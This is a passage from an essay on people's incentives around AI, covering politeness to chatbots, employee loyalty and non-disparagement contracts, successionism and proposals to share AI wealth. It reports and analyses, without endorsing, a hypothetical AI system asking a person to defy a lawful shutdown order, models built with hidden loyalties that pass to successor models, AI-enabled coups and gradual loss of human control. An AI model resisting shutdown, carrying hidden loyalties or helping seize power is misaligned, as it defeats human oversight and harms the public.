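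*Mind Your Tone* (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions at five levels of politeness and gave the resulting 250 prompts to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the very polite prompts correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones. The difference, which made headlines, amounts to two questions out of 50.

A larger test found almost no difference in accuracy among the friendlier tones. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 570 questions, ten times in each tone. Accuracy averaged 88.70% for polite prompts, 88.47% for very polite ones and 88.63% for sycophantic ones. The highest and lowest averages differ by about one question. Across the ten runs with very polite prompts, accuracy ranged from 87.72% to 89.82%, a spread about nine times as large.

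*Does Tone Change the Answer* (2025) compared neutral, very polite and very rude prompts on GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with ten runs each. Rudeness lowered accuracy in some humanities subjects for the GPT and Llama models, but the effect mostly disappeared when results were combined across subjects. Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, scored 22,500 replies to prompts in three languages for qualities such as clarity, depth and toxicity. Politeness affected the replies, but the effect depended on the language and the model.

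Most of these models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may react differently. On this evidence, a person who says "please" only to get correct answers could stop without losing much.

The surveys barely separate people's other motives. The two answers Future reported, courtesy and fear of an uprising, add up to 100%, so people who hoped for better replies or worried about the AI's feelings were probably counted as courteous. For most people, courtesy is likely a habit carried over from talking to other people, and nothing about AI would change it. Concern for the AI's welfare, however, depends on whether chatbots can feel anything. Someone with that concern would also care about how companies train and retire their models, which matters more than one word in a prompt.

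Trying to appease a future AI makes sense only if it will see the record and care about it, so anyone serious about appeasement would need to stay logged in and keep every conversation. Politeness survives the many-gods objection better than the basilisk does, because it takes only a second and it is hard to imagine an AI that punishes people for saying "thank you". But an AI judging someone would have far better evidence, such as how they treated other people.

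### Praise that future models might read

Language models learn from public text, so people who write online may reach future models too. Cowen advised writers to treat AI as part of their audience in *If you are reading this, AI, please be kind*, a Bloomberg column from January 2025. One of his reasons was that scholars tend to cite people who cite them, and models learn norms of reciprocity from human writing, so models might pass on the ideas of writers who treat AI well. "So be nice to them and recognize their importance," he wrote. He called part of this conjecture and admitted that nobody knows if models have such a tendency.

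Cowen hopes to gain influence over readers, and a kind of immortality if later models can imitate him well. He doesn't mention being spared any harm. The same is true of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who would pay to make sure his site is in the training data. Gwern argues that people who don't write are erasing their values and preferences from the future. He also thinks a superintelligence might one day recreate people from what they wrote. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (2025) traces serious discussion of writing for AI back to him, and says few people do it so far. The essay compares the hope of resurrection to Pascal's wager, since a writer who is wrong has only wasted some time. For people who would hate to be recreated, the same reasoning favors publishing nothing.

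In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander doubts that any of this would sway a powerful model. Companies train their models to be neutral on sensitive subjects such as religion, whatever the underlying text says. If they didn't, one essay would be lost among millions of others. A superintelligence that thought a question through for itself wouldn't need the essay. He thinks writing can influence AI only somewhere between those two cases. His objections apply at least as strongly to praise, which contains no argument that could convince a model.

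*Don't write for LLMs, just record everything* argues that if people build an aligned superintelligence, nobody will need to have won its favor. A misaligned one may have learned mostly from text that other AI systems wrote, and the best its admirers can hope for is "being sold to aliens".

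## When self-interest becomes allegiance to an AI system

Most people who race for a position want shares or a salary from companies that people still run, and aren't trying to please a future superintelligence. But they are joining the side they expect to win before the outcome is settled, which looks a lot like bandwagoning. Whether it is bandwagoning depends on whom they are joining and what they would do for that side later.

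### Safety and profit

Political scientists disagree about why states side with a stronger power. Stephen Walt defined bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger. He found it rare, because states under threat usually "balance", meaning they ally with others against the threat. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, replies that Walt found few cases because he studied only states under threat. Walt had named two motives for bandwagoning, avoiding attack and sharing the spoils of victory, but his definition excluded the second. Schweller thinks profit is the usual motive, and that giving in to a threat is closer to capitulation.

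He compares states that follow an aggressor for gain to jackals that follow a lion and eat what it leaves. One of his examples is Mussolini's Italy, which joined the war against France in 1940. Other states join a power because it seems to represent the future. Germany's victories that spring persuaded Japan to join the Axis, and the Japanese slogan at the time was "Don't miss the bus."

People pursue AI wealth for both safety and profit, and the two motives lead to different behavior. Someone who wants safety should stop once she has it. If the engineer sells her shares as they vest and spreads the money across other investments, she is probably seeking safety. If her target rises from $10 million to $50 million as she approaches it, she is more likely seeking profit. People who fear AI can also balance against it, as Alice Blair did when she left MIT for an AI safety organization.

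The belief that AGI is inevitable, which Sun described to Qureshi, has a similar effect in the AI industry. A worried researcher at Anthropic can reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would keep building AGI if she quit, so she may as well stay, make the product safer and secure a stake.

Bandwagoners often choose badly. Italy ended up on the weaker side of the Second World War once the United States entered it. Napoleon and Hitler both attacked states that had cooperated with them, and Schweller thinks those attacks created the coalitions that defeated them. An AI powerful enough to rule alone could turn on its helpers without risking defeat by such a coalition.

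### Six steps from user to servant

The table sets out a ladder of conduct, from ordinary use of AI to taking its side against people.

| Conduct | What changes | What would show that a person has got there |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | She saves time and owes the supplier nothing | She uses it regularly but would switch to a better product |
| Owning AI shares | She gains when the company gains | She chose the shares herself and didn't just get them through an index fund |
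| Depending on the shares | She can no longer afford for the company to fail | A 60% fall would cost her the house or her retirement, and she still doesn't sell |
| Defending the company in public | Her reputation is now at stake as well as her money | She opposes a rule for her company that she would support for its rivals |
| Hiding its faults | Other people lose information they need to protect themselves | She knows of a serious danger and keeps quiet even when she could safely report it |
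| Obeying an AI against human authority | The machine's instructions outrank the law | She ignores a lawful order to shut a system down because the system asked her to |

People can take the steps in any order, and most never go beyond the first three. Those three are mainly about money, and a shareholder can usually reverse them by selling. Defending a company in public is harder to interpret, since some people defend Anthropic or OpenAI only because they think the company is right. How they would treat a rival is therefore a better test of allegiance than how warmly they speak.

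Hiding a danger is much more serious because it can harm strangers, but it is still loyalty to a company. An employee who conceals a fault in a model may not care about the model at all and may be happy to delete it if her employer asks.

### The company, its leader and the AI

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how hard it is to tell loyalties apart. The board dismissed Sam Altman, and Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said he had withheld information from them and in some cases had been "outright lying to the board". Altman returned after staff threatened to leave en masse (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell interview*). More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft.

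The OpenAI employees who signed the letter were ready to leave the company to follow its chief executive, which looks like loyalty to a leader. Many of them also stood to receive money from a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was in doubt without him. Peer pressure probably led some to sign. None of these explanations involves loyalty to an AI system.

The best-known case of an insider taking an AI's side is Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google. In 2022 he came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published his conversations with it and said he had found it a lawyer at its request. Google rejected his claims and fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

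Users can become attached to a model too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. They were angry on the model's behalf, not because they owned shares. Lemoine's belief and the users' affection both explain loyalty to an AI better than a wish for wealth does.

### What can carry someone upward

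A person whose entire income depends on one company has a reason to hide its faults. Suppose an engineer has $2 million of vested shares and $3 million of unvested ones when she discovers a dangerous flaw. If she reports it and the share price falls 5%, she loses $250,000. If the company also finds a reason to dismiss her, she loses the $3 million, plus $100,000 on the shares she keeps. A nurse whose pension fund holds $500 of the same stock loses $25. The engineer's financial reason to stay silent is therefore mostly the risk of losing her job and unvested shares, since the fall in the share price accounts for little of her potential loss.

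A contract can also put the vested $2 million at risk, as OpenAI's exit agreements did with vested equity until May 2024. According to a Vox report quoted by Willison (2024), the terms forbade former employees from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars. Gizmodo reports that some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign.

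Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. In a statement quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, he said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

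Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* covers both his statement and Vox's follow-up reporting. According to Gizmodo, Vox had obtained documents with clawback terms that Altman and the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had reportedly signed. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that Altman knew about the terms, but it does show that the company's leaders were responsible for them.

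On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes this as releasing a majority of past employees. NBC Los Angeles explains that the exception was people whose agreements bound both sides. Kokotajlo would keep his shares, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign.

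Hilton disclosed his agreement the next day, so evidently he had not kept quiet out of loyalty. While such a contract is in force, outsiders can't tell whether an employee is silent out of devotion or fear. The threat can keep employees quiet even if the company never carries it out.

### Money and belief

Money could also change what people sincerely think. Researchers could test this for AI by giving randomly chosen people shares in AI companies and then asking them how dangerous they think AI is. Nobody seems to have done this, but experiments on other subjects suggest what the result might be.

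Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and assigned one to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both predicted what the judge would award. The plaintiffs predicted much larger awards, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. The gap was smaller among pairs who learned their roles only after reading the documents, and only 6% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start.

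If the same is true of AI, it matters whether someone studies the risks before or after acquiring a stake. A researcher who formed her opinions at university has some protection against the influence of a later stake, but a 22-year-old who receives stock in her first job will read nearly all the evidence after becoming an owner.

Ownership can also teach people about risks. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen Israeli voters financial assets to trade before the 2015 election. The traders became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. Their assets gave them little direct reason to do so, and the economists think following the markets made them more aware of the costs of conflict. AI investors might likewise learn more about AI's dangers than people who never think about the industry.

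People also misjudge evidence about AI when they have no money at stake. In two experiments with German citizens, *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* found that existing attitudes toward AI caused substantial motivated reasoning in all three policy areas it covered. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports what one wants to believe. Selling all their shares therefore probably wouldn't make people less enthusiastic about AI.

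Bias at work may look more like neglecting problems than lying about them. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that developers of AI agents were keen to address risks that threatened the product's success, such as poor performance, but less motivated to address those that raised costs, competed with product goals or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. The researchers suggest helping developers see how such risks harm users, but they think this works only if managers give safety the same priority as commercial goals.

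Colleagues and friends influence people too. One of Sun's friends, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI companies. Some had chosen their dissertation topics to help them get those jobs. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, Sun has watched many independent writers and policy advocates join AI companies. Her evidence is secondhand and comes from one city, and the new employees may be just as critical in private. But the public has fewer critics who can speak freely, and the newcomers now work with people whose friendship and income depend on the same company.

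Sun also describes "vice signaling", in which young founders gain status by seeming not to care about the consequences. The startup Mechanize, for example, advertises that it will automate all human labor. Someone in that circle who raises a safety concern risks losing standing among her friends, even if she owns no shares.

### The industry's political money

AI companies and their owners also defend their interests with campaign donations. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million committed. It favors a single, lighter national framework over differing state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state safety law for frontier AI companies. Meta set up its own committees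 for state elections.

In February 2026 Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. So a large stake in AI doesn't determine what a company lobbies for, although Anthropic's business would also benefit from rules that burdened its rivals more.

Most of this spending counts on the ladder as defending a company in public. It comes from companies and very rich individuals, so it shows little about what ordinary employees think. Brockman and Andreessen want people like themselves to make decisions about AI with less government interference, which is very different from wanting AI to make those decisions. Still, if weaker rules left nobody able to notice or stop a dangerous system, the donors' intentions wouldn't matter much.

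### People who would welcome machine rule

Some people think that machines should eventually take over. The roboticist Hans Moravec regarded future machines as humanity's children. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, urged people to prepare for succession and not resist it in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". The founders of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress, declared in 2022 that it had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

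On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, Sutton argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Someone could accept all four claims and still think the result would be terrible, so Sutton needs a separate moral argument to show that it would be good. He compares AI to children, whom parents don't expect to control forever, but parents normally expect to still be alive when their children grow up.

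Other successionists set conditions. Daniel Faggella, who organizes events on the subject, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that he would prefer that it determine the future. His view does not support whichever system wins the race, and could justify opposing an AI that had nothing valuable about it.

Sun has heard blunter versions in private. At one workshop, a man told her that while everyone else worried about what would happen to humans, he worried, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" He thought superintelligent AI was more deserving. Another influential person said he was much more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what happened to humans next year. Sun didn't name either person, so nobody can check the remarks. She says such views are not common at the leading companies.

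Qureshi wondered if these people were just posing. Sun agreed that people in the industry exaggerate, but she thinks edgy jokes let them express what they can't say seriously. Someone who thinks machines deserve to rule doesn't need a personal motive. The merit of Sutton's argument doesn't depend on whether he owns shares. A person who wants $10 million to escape the underclass, however, needs a future in which people still own things.

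### How far a new ruler would need helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Today soldiers and officials can stop a plot by refusing to take part, as they did in Moscow in 1991, but a plotter with capable machines, like the rulers in Laine's argument, wouldn't need their cooperation.

The paper describes several ways this could happen, and in each the AI systems serve a human ruler. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. A spy or the leader of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helps create. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

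People plotting a coup with AI would need helpers most at the beginning, because somebody has to train the model, approve its release or skip an audit. An employee who habitually hides her company's faults could help them without knowing about the coup. The plotters would need her much less once the systems worked. In Schweller's analogy, lions share their kill to keep the jackals from joining a rival coalition, but a ruler with an army of machines would have much less reason to share.

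To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train models to refuse to assist coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These measures would also protect employees, who would no longer have to decide alone whether an order was suspicious.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without any plot to take it, even if nobody prefers machines to people. It extends Laine's point about states to companies and cultures, which also serve people partly because they need people. Any manager, official or parent may have a good reason to hand a decision to AI, since it is cheaper or better and anyone who refuses falls behind those who don't.

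Suppose a hospital adopts an AI system to decide which patients to treat first. A nurse can overrule it, but after a few years she must write a report each time she does, and insurers question every exception, so she stops. She now does what the system recommends, but she is obeying the hospital. She would be showing allegiance to the AI if she kept following it after the hospital had told her to switch it off.

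On this account, reliance is more worrying than devotion, because millions of people could give up control this way without owning AI shares or admiring the technology. This is still a forecast, and courts and voters can require human decisions even when machines would be cheaper. People may also insist on human decisions in medicine and politics.

### Why most positioning stops short

The engineer's shares would probably be worthless if humans lost control of AI, so she has a financial interest in people staying in charge, unless she expects a special reward from the AI, as a believer in Roko's basilisk might.

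Profit from AI can also pay for resistance to it. Schweller quotes the historian Roy Douglas, who pointed out that a jackal's pickings give it the strength to resist the lion later. Some people who join AI companies may likewise be following a rising power while preparing to oppose it, though this works only if they don't keep delaying their opposition until more of their shares vest.

Some employees do leave. Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team responsible for controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He stayed in the industry, joining Anthropic within two weeks. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks. A California law passed in 2025 now protects employees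 who report catastrophic risks at frontier AI companies. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the employees' letter are more recent examples of open dissent.

These cases show that financial ties don't always silence people, but they can't show how often they do. The public hears about resignations but not about employees who decide to say nothing. The signers of the employees' letter also risked much less than Kokotajlo did, and some of them may defend their companies on other subjects. Anonymous surveys asking staff whether they had ever withheld a safety concern would be far more informative than resignations or the letter.

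The evidence so far suggests that people racing for a position are mostly siding with a powerful company, rather than an AI system, for safety or profit. The serious risk of allegiance to the AI itself seems to come from people who think it deserves to rule or who grow attached to it. People who only want a secure position are more likely to do harm by keeping quiet about a danger, which is easier to prevent. For example, a single memo from OpenAI freed most of its former staff to speak.

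## Proposals to spread ownership of AI wealth

If people are racing to secure a position because they fear having no income after AGI, a guaranteed share of AI's profits might calm them. Economists, politicians and AI companies have proposed many kinds of broad ownership, which would give most people a direct or collective claim on the income from AI. The proposals differ in who would own what, who would pay and how soon anyone would benefit.

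### Promises from the companies

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed that AI companies sign a contract now to give away part of any extreme profits later. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at a profit of $120 billion. A company earning $3 trillion would owe about $371 billion, or $46 for each person on Earth.

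Signing a windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any extremely large profits, would cost a company almost nothing today, because it will probably never earn enough to owe anything. The clause would hardly slow the race, since the winner's shareholders would still keep most of the profit. A company that earned 2.5% of world output might also be hard to sue if it refused to pay. No frontier AI company is known to have signed.

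OpenAI once had a similar rule. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it dropped the caps and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also got the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This arrangement is worth more to the foundation than the caps were if OpenAI does moderately well, but probably much less if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, the outcome the caps were designed for.

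Anthropic announced its own version in October 2026. The company will put 5% of its shares into the fund if stockholders approve, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline not yet disclosed. If the steps compound, a tenfold rise would allow five additions, which could bring the fund to 15%. Together, the fund, Anthropic's founders and its employee donation program will devote about 20% of the company's shares to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

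At November's offer price, the first 5% of Anthropic's stock committed to the fund was worth about $75 billion, or about $280 for each American adult. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public has no legal claim on it. Anthropic says only that it "might explore" large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to specific populations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public. He also said he intended to give "every kid in America" one share in SpaceX next year, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*.

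### Shares and computing power for each citizen

Sam Altman proposed a much larger transfer in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in their own shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land each year in cash. A national fund would divide both among all citizens over 18. Altman estimated that after ten years each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year. Existing shareholders would give up 22% of their holdings over ten years and about half over 27 years.

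In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a slice of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate. It would help people who have a use for a very capable AI, and others could sell their slice to them. He did not say who would pay for the chips.

The United States has already enacted a small version of citizen ownership for children. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money stays in funds that track American shares until the child turns 18. At a 7% annual return, it would grow to about $3,400. Since July 2026, families have also been able to add up to $5,000 a year. At the same return, a child whose family added the full amount every year would have about $173,000. The accounts do nothing for today's young adults. They give every eligible child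 something, but they could widen the gap between children because parents with money to spare will use the allowance most.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund invests on behalf of a whole population. Norway's fund, built from oil profits, has $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 per resident. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, or about $12,000 per resident, through its ordinary budget rather than paying residents directly. Alaska's fund has more than $80 billion and pays residents a dividend, which ranged from $1,000 to $3,284 between 2021 and 2025.

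In April 2026 OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, and that in June Trump said his team would look into it. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that Altman offered 5% of OpenAI, worth nearly $43 billion at the time, and wanted its rivals to contribute the same share. No rival had agreed, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress. In 2021 Altman had proposed a tax under which large companies would hand over 2.5% every year, so the 5% offer equals about two years of that tax.

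Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would take 50% of the shares of major AI companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a newsletter that opposes the plan, estimates that the government's half would be worth $7 trillion. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey that found majority support for a transfer of that size. Many Americans already own some of these companies through pension funds, so part of the government's gain would come out of their own savings.

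Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance funds like Norway's and Alaska's. Both governments had rights to the oil before anyone pumped it, whereas an AI company belongs to its shareholders. An AI company's staff and future investments can also move abroad, while oil fields can't. The objection is strong against a forced transfer of half the shares but much weaker against a voluntary gift of 5%.

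The companies also have reasons to offer a stake. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. A government that profits from AI companies would lose money by restraining them, and Thubron reports that critics worry the state would be both shareholder and regulator.

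### What a 10% stake would pay

*El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, values Altman's proposed 5% stake in six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) at about $800 billion, which implies that the six are worth about $16 trillion together. If a public fund owned 10% of them, or $1.6 trillion, and paid out 4% of its value each year to 270 million American adults, it would distribute $64 billion a year, or about $237 per adult. If the companies' value rose tenfold, the payment would rise to about $2,370.

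| Share the public owns | Yearly payment per adult, companies worth $16 trillion | Yearly payment per adult, companies worth $160 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $119 | $1,185 |
| 10% | $237 | $2,370 |
| 50% | $1,185 | $11,850 |

Even the largest payment is below the American poverty line for a single person, about $16,000 a year. For payments from a 10% stake to reach that line, the companies would have to become nearly 70 times as valuable as they are now. A fund could pay more if AI raised the return on capital well above today's levels.

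Hill and Menke consider Altman's plan much too small because, as they describe it, the government would sell the shares and use up the money. Selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if prices rose 10% a year, or about $520 per adult per year, and nothing would be left afterwards. They want a permanent fund that spends only its returns, like Norway's. That would pay less at first, but it would still be paying when AI might have ended most wages.

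### Which claims would keep their value

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) compares such proposals in a simple model. In the model, production requires machines, including chips and robots, and instructions, which come from people or AI software. Neither is of much use without the other. Once AI can supply all the instructions, it can run on every available chip, and machines become the scarce input. Machine owners' share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software approach zero.

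A token tax, which charges for the use of AI models, raises less as AI services' share of national income falls. At first it might reduce inequality more than a tax on capital would, because even fewer people own AI software than own capital. If AI services earn 20% of national income, a 30% tax on those earnings raises 6% of national income. If their share falls to 1%, the same tax raises 0.3%. In practice, the price of a token also covers the cost of the chips, so revenue from a real token tax would probably fall more slowly than in the economic model.

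The two strongest policies are a basic income funded by capital taxes and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone an equal holding of capital. Growiec and colleagues abbreviate the second as UBC, but it is different from Altman's universal basic compute. If all income came from machines, taxing 40% of it and dividing the money equally would give people the same income in the first year as putting ownership of 40% of all machines into equal accounts.

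The policies differ in later years. Under the tax, a few people still own the machines, so they have a reason to hide profits, move them abroad or lobby to keep the basic income from growing as fast as their own income, while basic capital grows with the economy automatically. Growiec and colleagues add that people must be barred from buying or selling these holdings, or ownership would concentrate again.

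They also assess the permits proposed in *AI 2040*, under which companies would bid for the right to build chips and robots and the state would pay the proceeds to citizens. In the model, the permits work like a capital tax, but they are harder to evade because a company pays before it builds anything.

The model doesn't include universal basic compute, but it suggests that the policy would work better as a right to a fixed share of all chips than as a right to a fixed number of tokens, which would become nearly worthless as tokens got cheaper. Chips are the scarce input, so a share of them would keep its value.

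Growiec and colleagues don't estimate how large these effects would be or how soon they would arrive. They also assume that people still control AI and that courts still protect human property.

### Whether taxing capital would help workers

Trammell and Patel argue that a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. Under a flat tax, the richest people would keep pulling ahead, and if the tax weren't worldwide, investors would build elsewhere. When capital returns 5% a year, a country that raises its tax has about a decade before a rival with lower taxes has twice as much capital, but when capital returns 100%, it has a year.

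They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of inherited wealth is money people meant to spend but died too early to use, so taxing it discourages saving less than other capital taxes do. They think a tax on land and natural resources would raise too little, because these earn only a small share of income today. They admit that a capital tax would slow growth, and would slow it more after automation than today.

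Albrecht replies that as long as labor still matters, taxing capital lowers wages. Savers will fund new machines only if the after-tax return is worth waiting for. If a tax cuts that return, they fund fewer machines until it rises again, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop savers from moving capital to another country, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

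Suppose the production function is the same as in the earlier example, with an elasticity of 2 and a starting output of $100,000 per worker. Investors require a return of 19%, of which 15% covers depreciation and 4% is the reward for waiting. If the government takes half of the return left after depreciation and divides the money equally among workers, investors need 8% before tax to keep 4% after it, so they require 23% in total. The capital stock eventually shrinks by about 60%.

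| | Yearly wage | Payment from the tax | Total for a worker who owns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $118,900 | – | $118,900 |
| Just after the tax starts | $118,900 | $22,700 | $141,600 |
| After capital has shrunk | $90,400 | $17,900 | $108,300 |

The worker gains nearly $23,000 a year at first but eventually loses more than $10,000 a year. At 15% depreciation, the capital could shrink that much in about six years if owners stopped replacing worn-out machines.

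The finding that a tax on capital lowers wages depends on savers insisting on a fixed return, and the very rich may not. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg leaves most of his wealth invested in Meta rather than spending it. An owner who would keep building at almost any return wouldn't respond to the tax by consuming more, so wages would fall less.

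Albrecht's argument also matters less as labor's share of income shrinks. If labor earned 2% of national income, a tax could cost workers at most that 2%, while even a modest tax on the other 98% would bring them more. So his objection is strong for the next decade or two but weak for the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe.

Governments could tax consumption before they tax capital. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, and Growiec and colleagues cite research by Korinek and Lockwood suggesting that it could handle much of the redistribution during the transition. Trammell and Patel agree that it is efficient but warn that capital would still end up in very few hands. On Patel's podcast, Trammell suggested that governments use a broad tax to buy shares and distribute them to everyone, which would spread ownership without singling out one famous company.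 If governments wait to tax capital, its owners may by then have enough political power to stop them.

### How people could lose their share

A claim on AI companies helps a worker only if she still has it when her wages disappear. Many Russians sold their privatization vouchers cheaply because they needed cash. Altman's 2021 plan would have banned people from selling or borrowing against future payments, and for much the same reason, Growiec and colleagues want holdings that nobody can sell. But under such a ban, someone facing eviction couldn't use her own wealth to stay in her home.

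Companies can also dilute a public stake by issuing new shares. If they increased their share count by 20% and the fund received none of the new shares, its 10% stake would become 8.3%, and the $2,370 payment would fall to about $1,975. The money raised might make the companies worth more and offset some or all of the loss, unless they sold the shares cheaply to insiders. A tax paid in shares, as in Altman's 2021 plan, would add to the public's stake each year.

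The fund could also own the wrong companies. Alex Imas, who now works on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls this the main risk of basic capital. On the podcast, Patel gave the example of Anthropic becoming worthless while some robotics company takes over. A fund that owned shares in the whole economy would be safer, though it would gain less if a few AI companies captured most of the profits.

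Imas worries that under a basic income, people who can't earn wages would depend on whoever is in power. He thinks ownership is more secure because a shareholder has property rights. Alaska's dividend shows how easily a government can cut a payment. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut that year's payment by about half to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the cut. Individual accounts aren't completely safe either, since Argentina's government took over private pension accounts in 2008.

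Alaskans and Argentines could still vote, strike and earn a living elsewhere, whereas people in an automated economy might only be able to vote. As Laine argued, a state that doesn't need their work has less reason to look after them. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people would keep some power because many of them could still do serious damage, for example with biological weapons. But a government that feared such attacks would have as much reason to watch its citizens closely as to pay them.

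Most of the proposals also leave out foreigners. If the fund in the example divided its 10% among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $8 a year, or $80 after a tenfold rise. Malaysia is studying its own AI wealth fund, which Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim based on Sanders's idea, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. The government has not said how it would pay for the fund. A country without major AI companies can tax local data centers or buy foreign shares, but it can't take half of OpenAI. Trammell and Patel say worldwide redistribution would be even more valuable than it is today, and even more utopian.

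### Fear of poverty and desire for rank

How much a proposal would reduce the urge to race depends partly on when people could count on the money.

| Proposal | When most people would benefit | Effect on a worker's reason to race |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | After a company earns extreme profits | Very small, because nobody knows if it will ever pay |
| Company foundations and funds | When their boards decide to pay | Very small, because workers have no claim |
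| Children's accounts | When the child turns 18 | Some comfort to parents |
| Public fund owning 10% of AI companies | Soon, but about $237 a year at today's values | Small unless values soar |
| Basic capital | Mostly after years of growth | Large if holdings are big and secure |
| Guaranteed minimum income | As soon as the law takes effect | Large for people who fear poverty |

The last row includes a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings and reduces the payment as they earn more. Imas points out that it would protect people from the day it became law, whereas basic capital would be little help to someone who lost her job within six months. A government could therefore use a negative income tax now and build up a fund for later.

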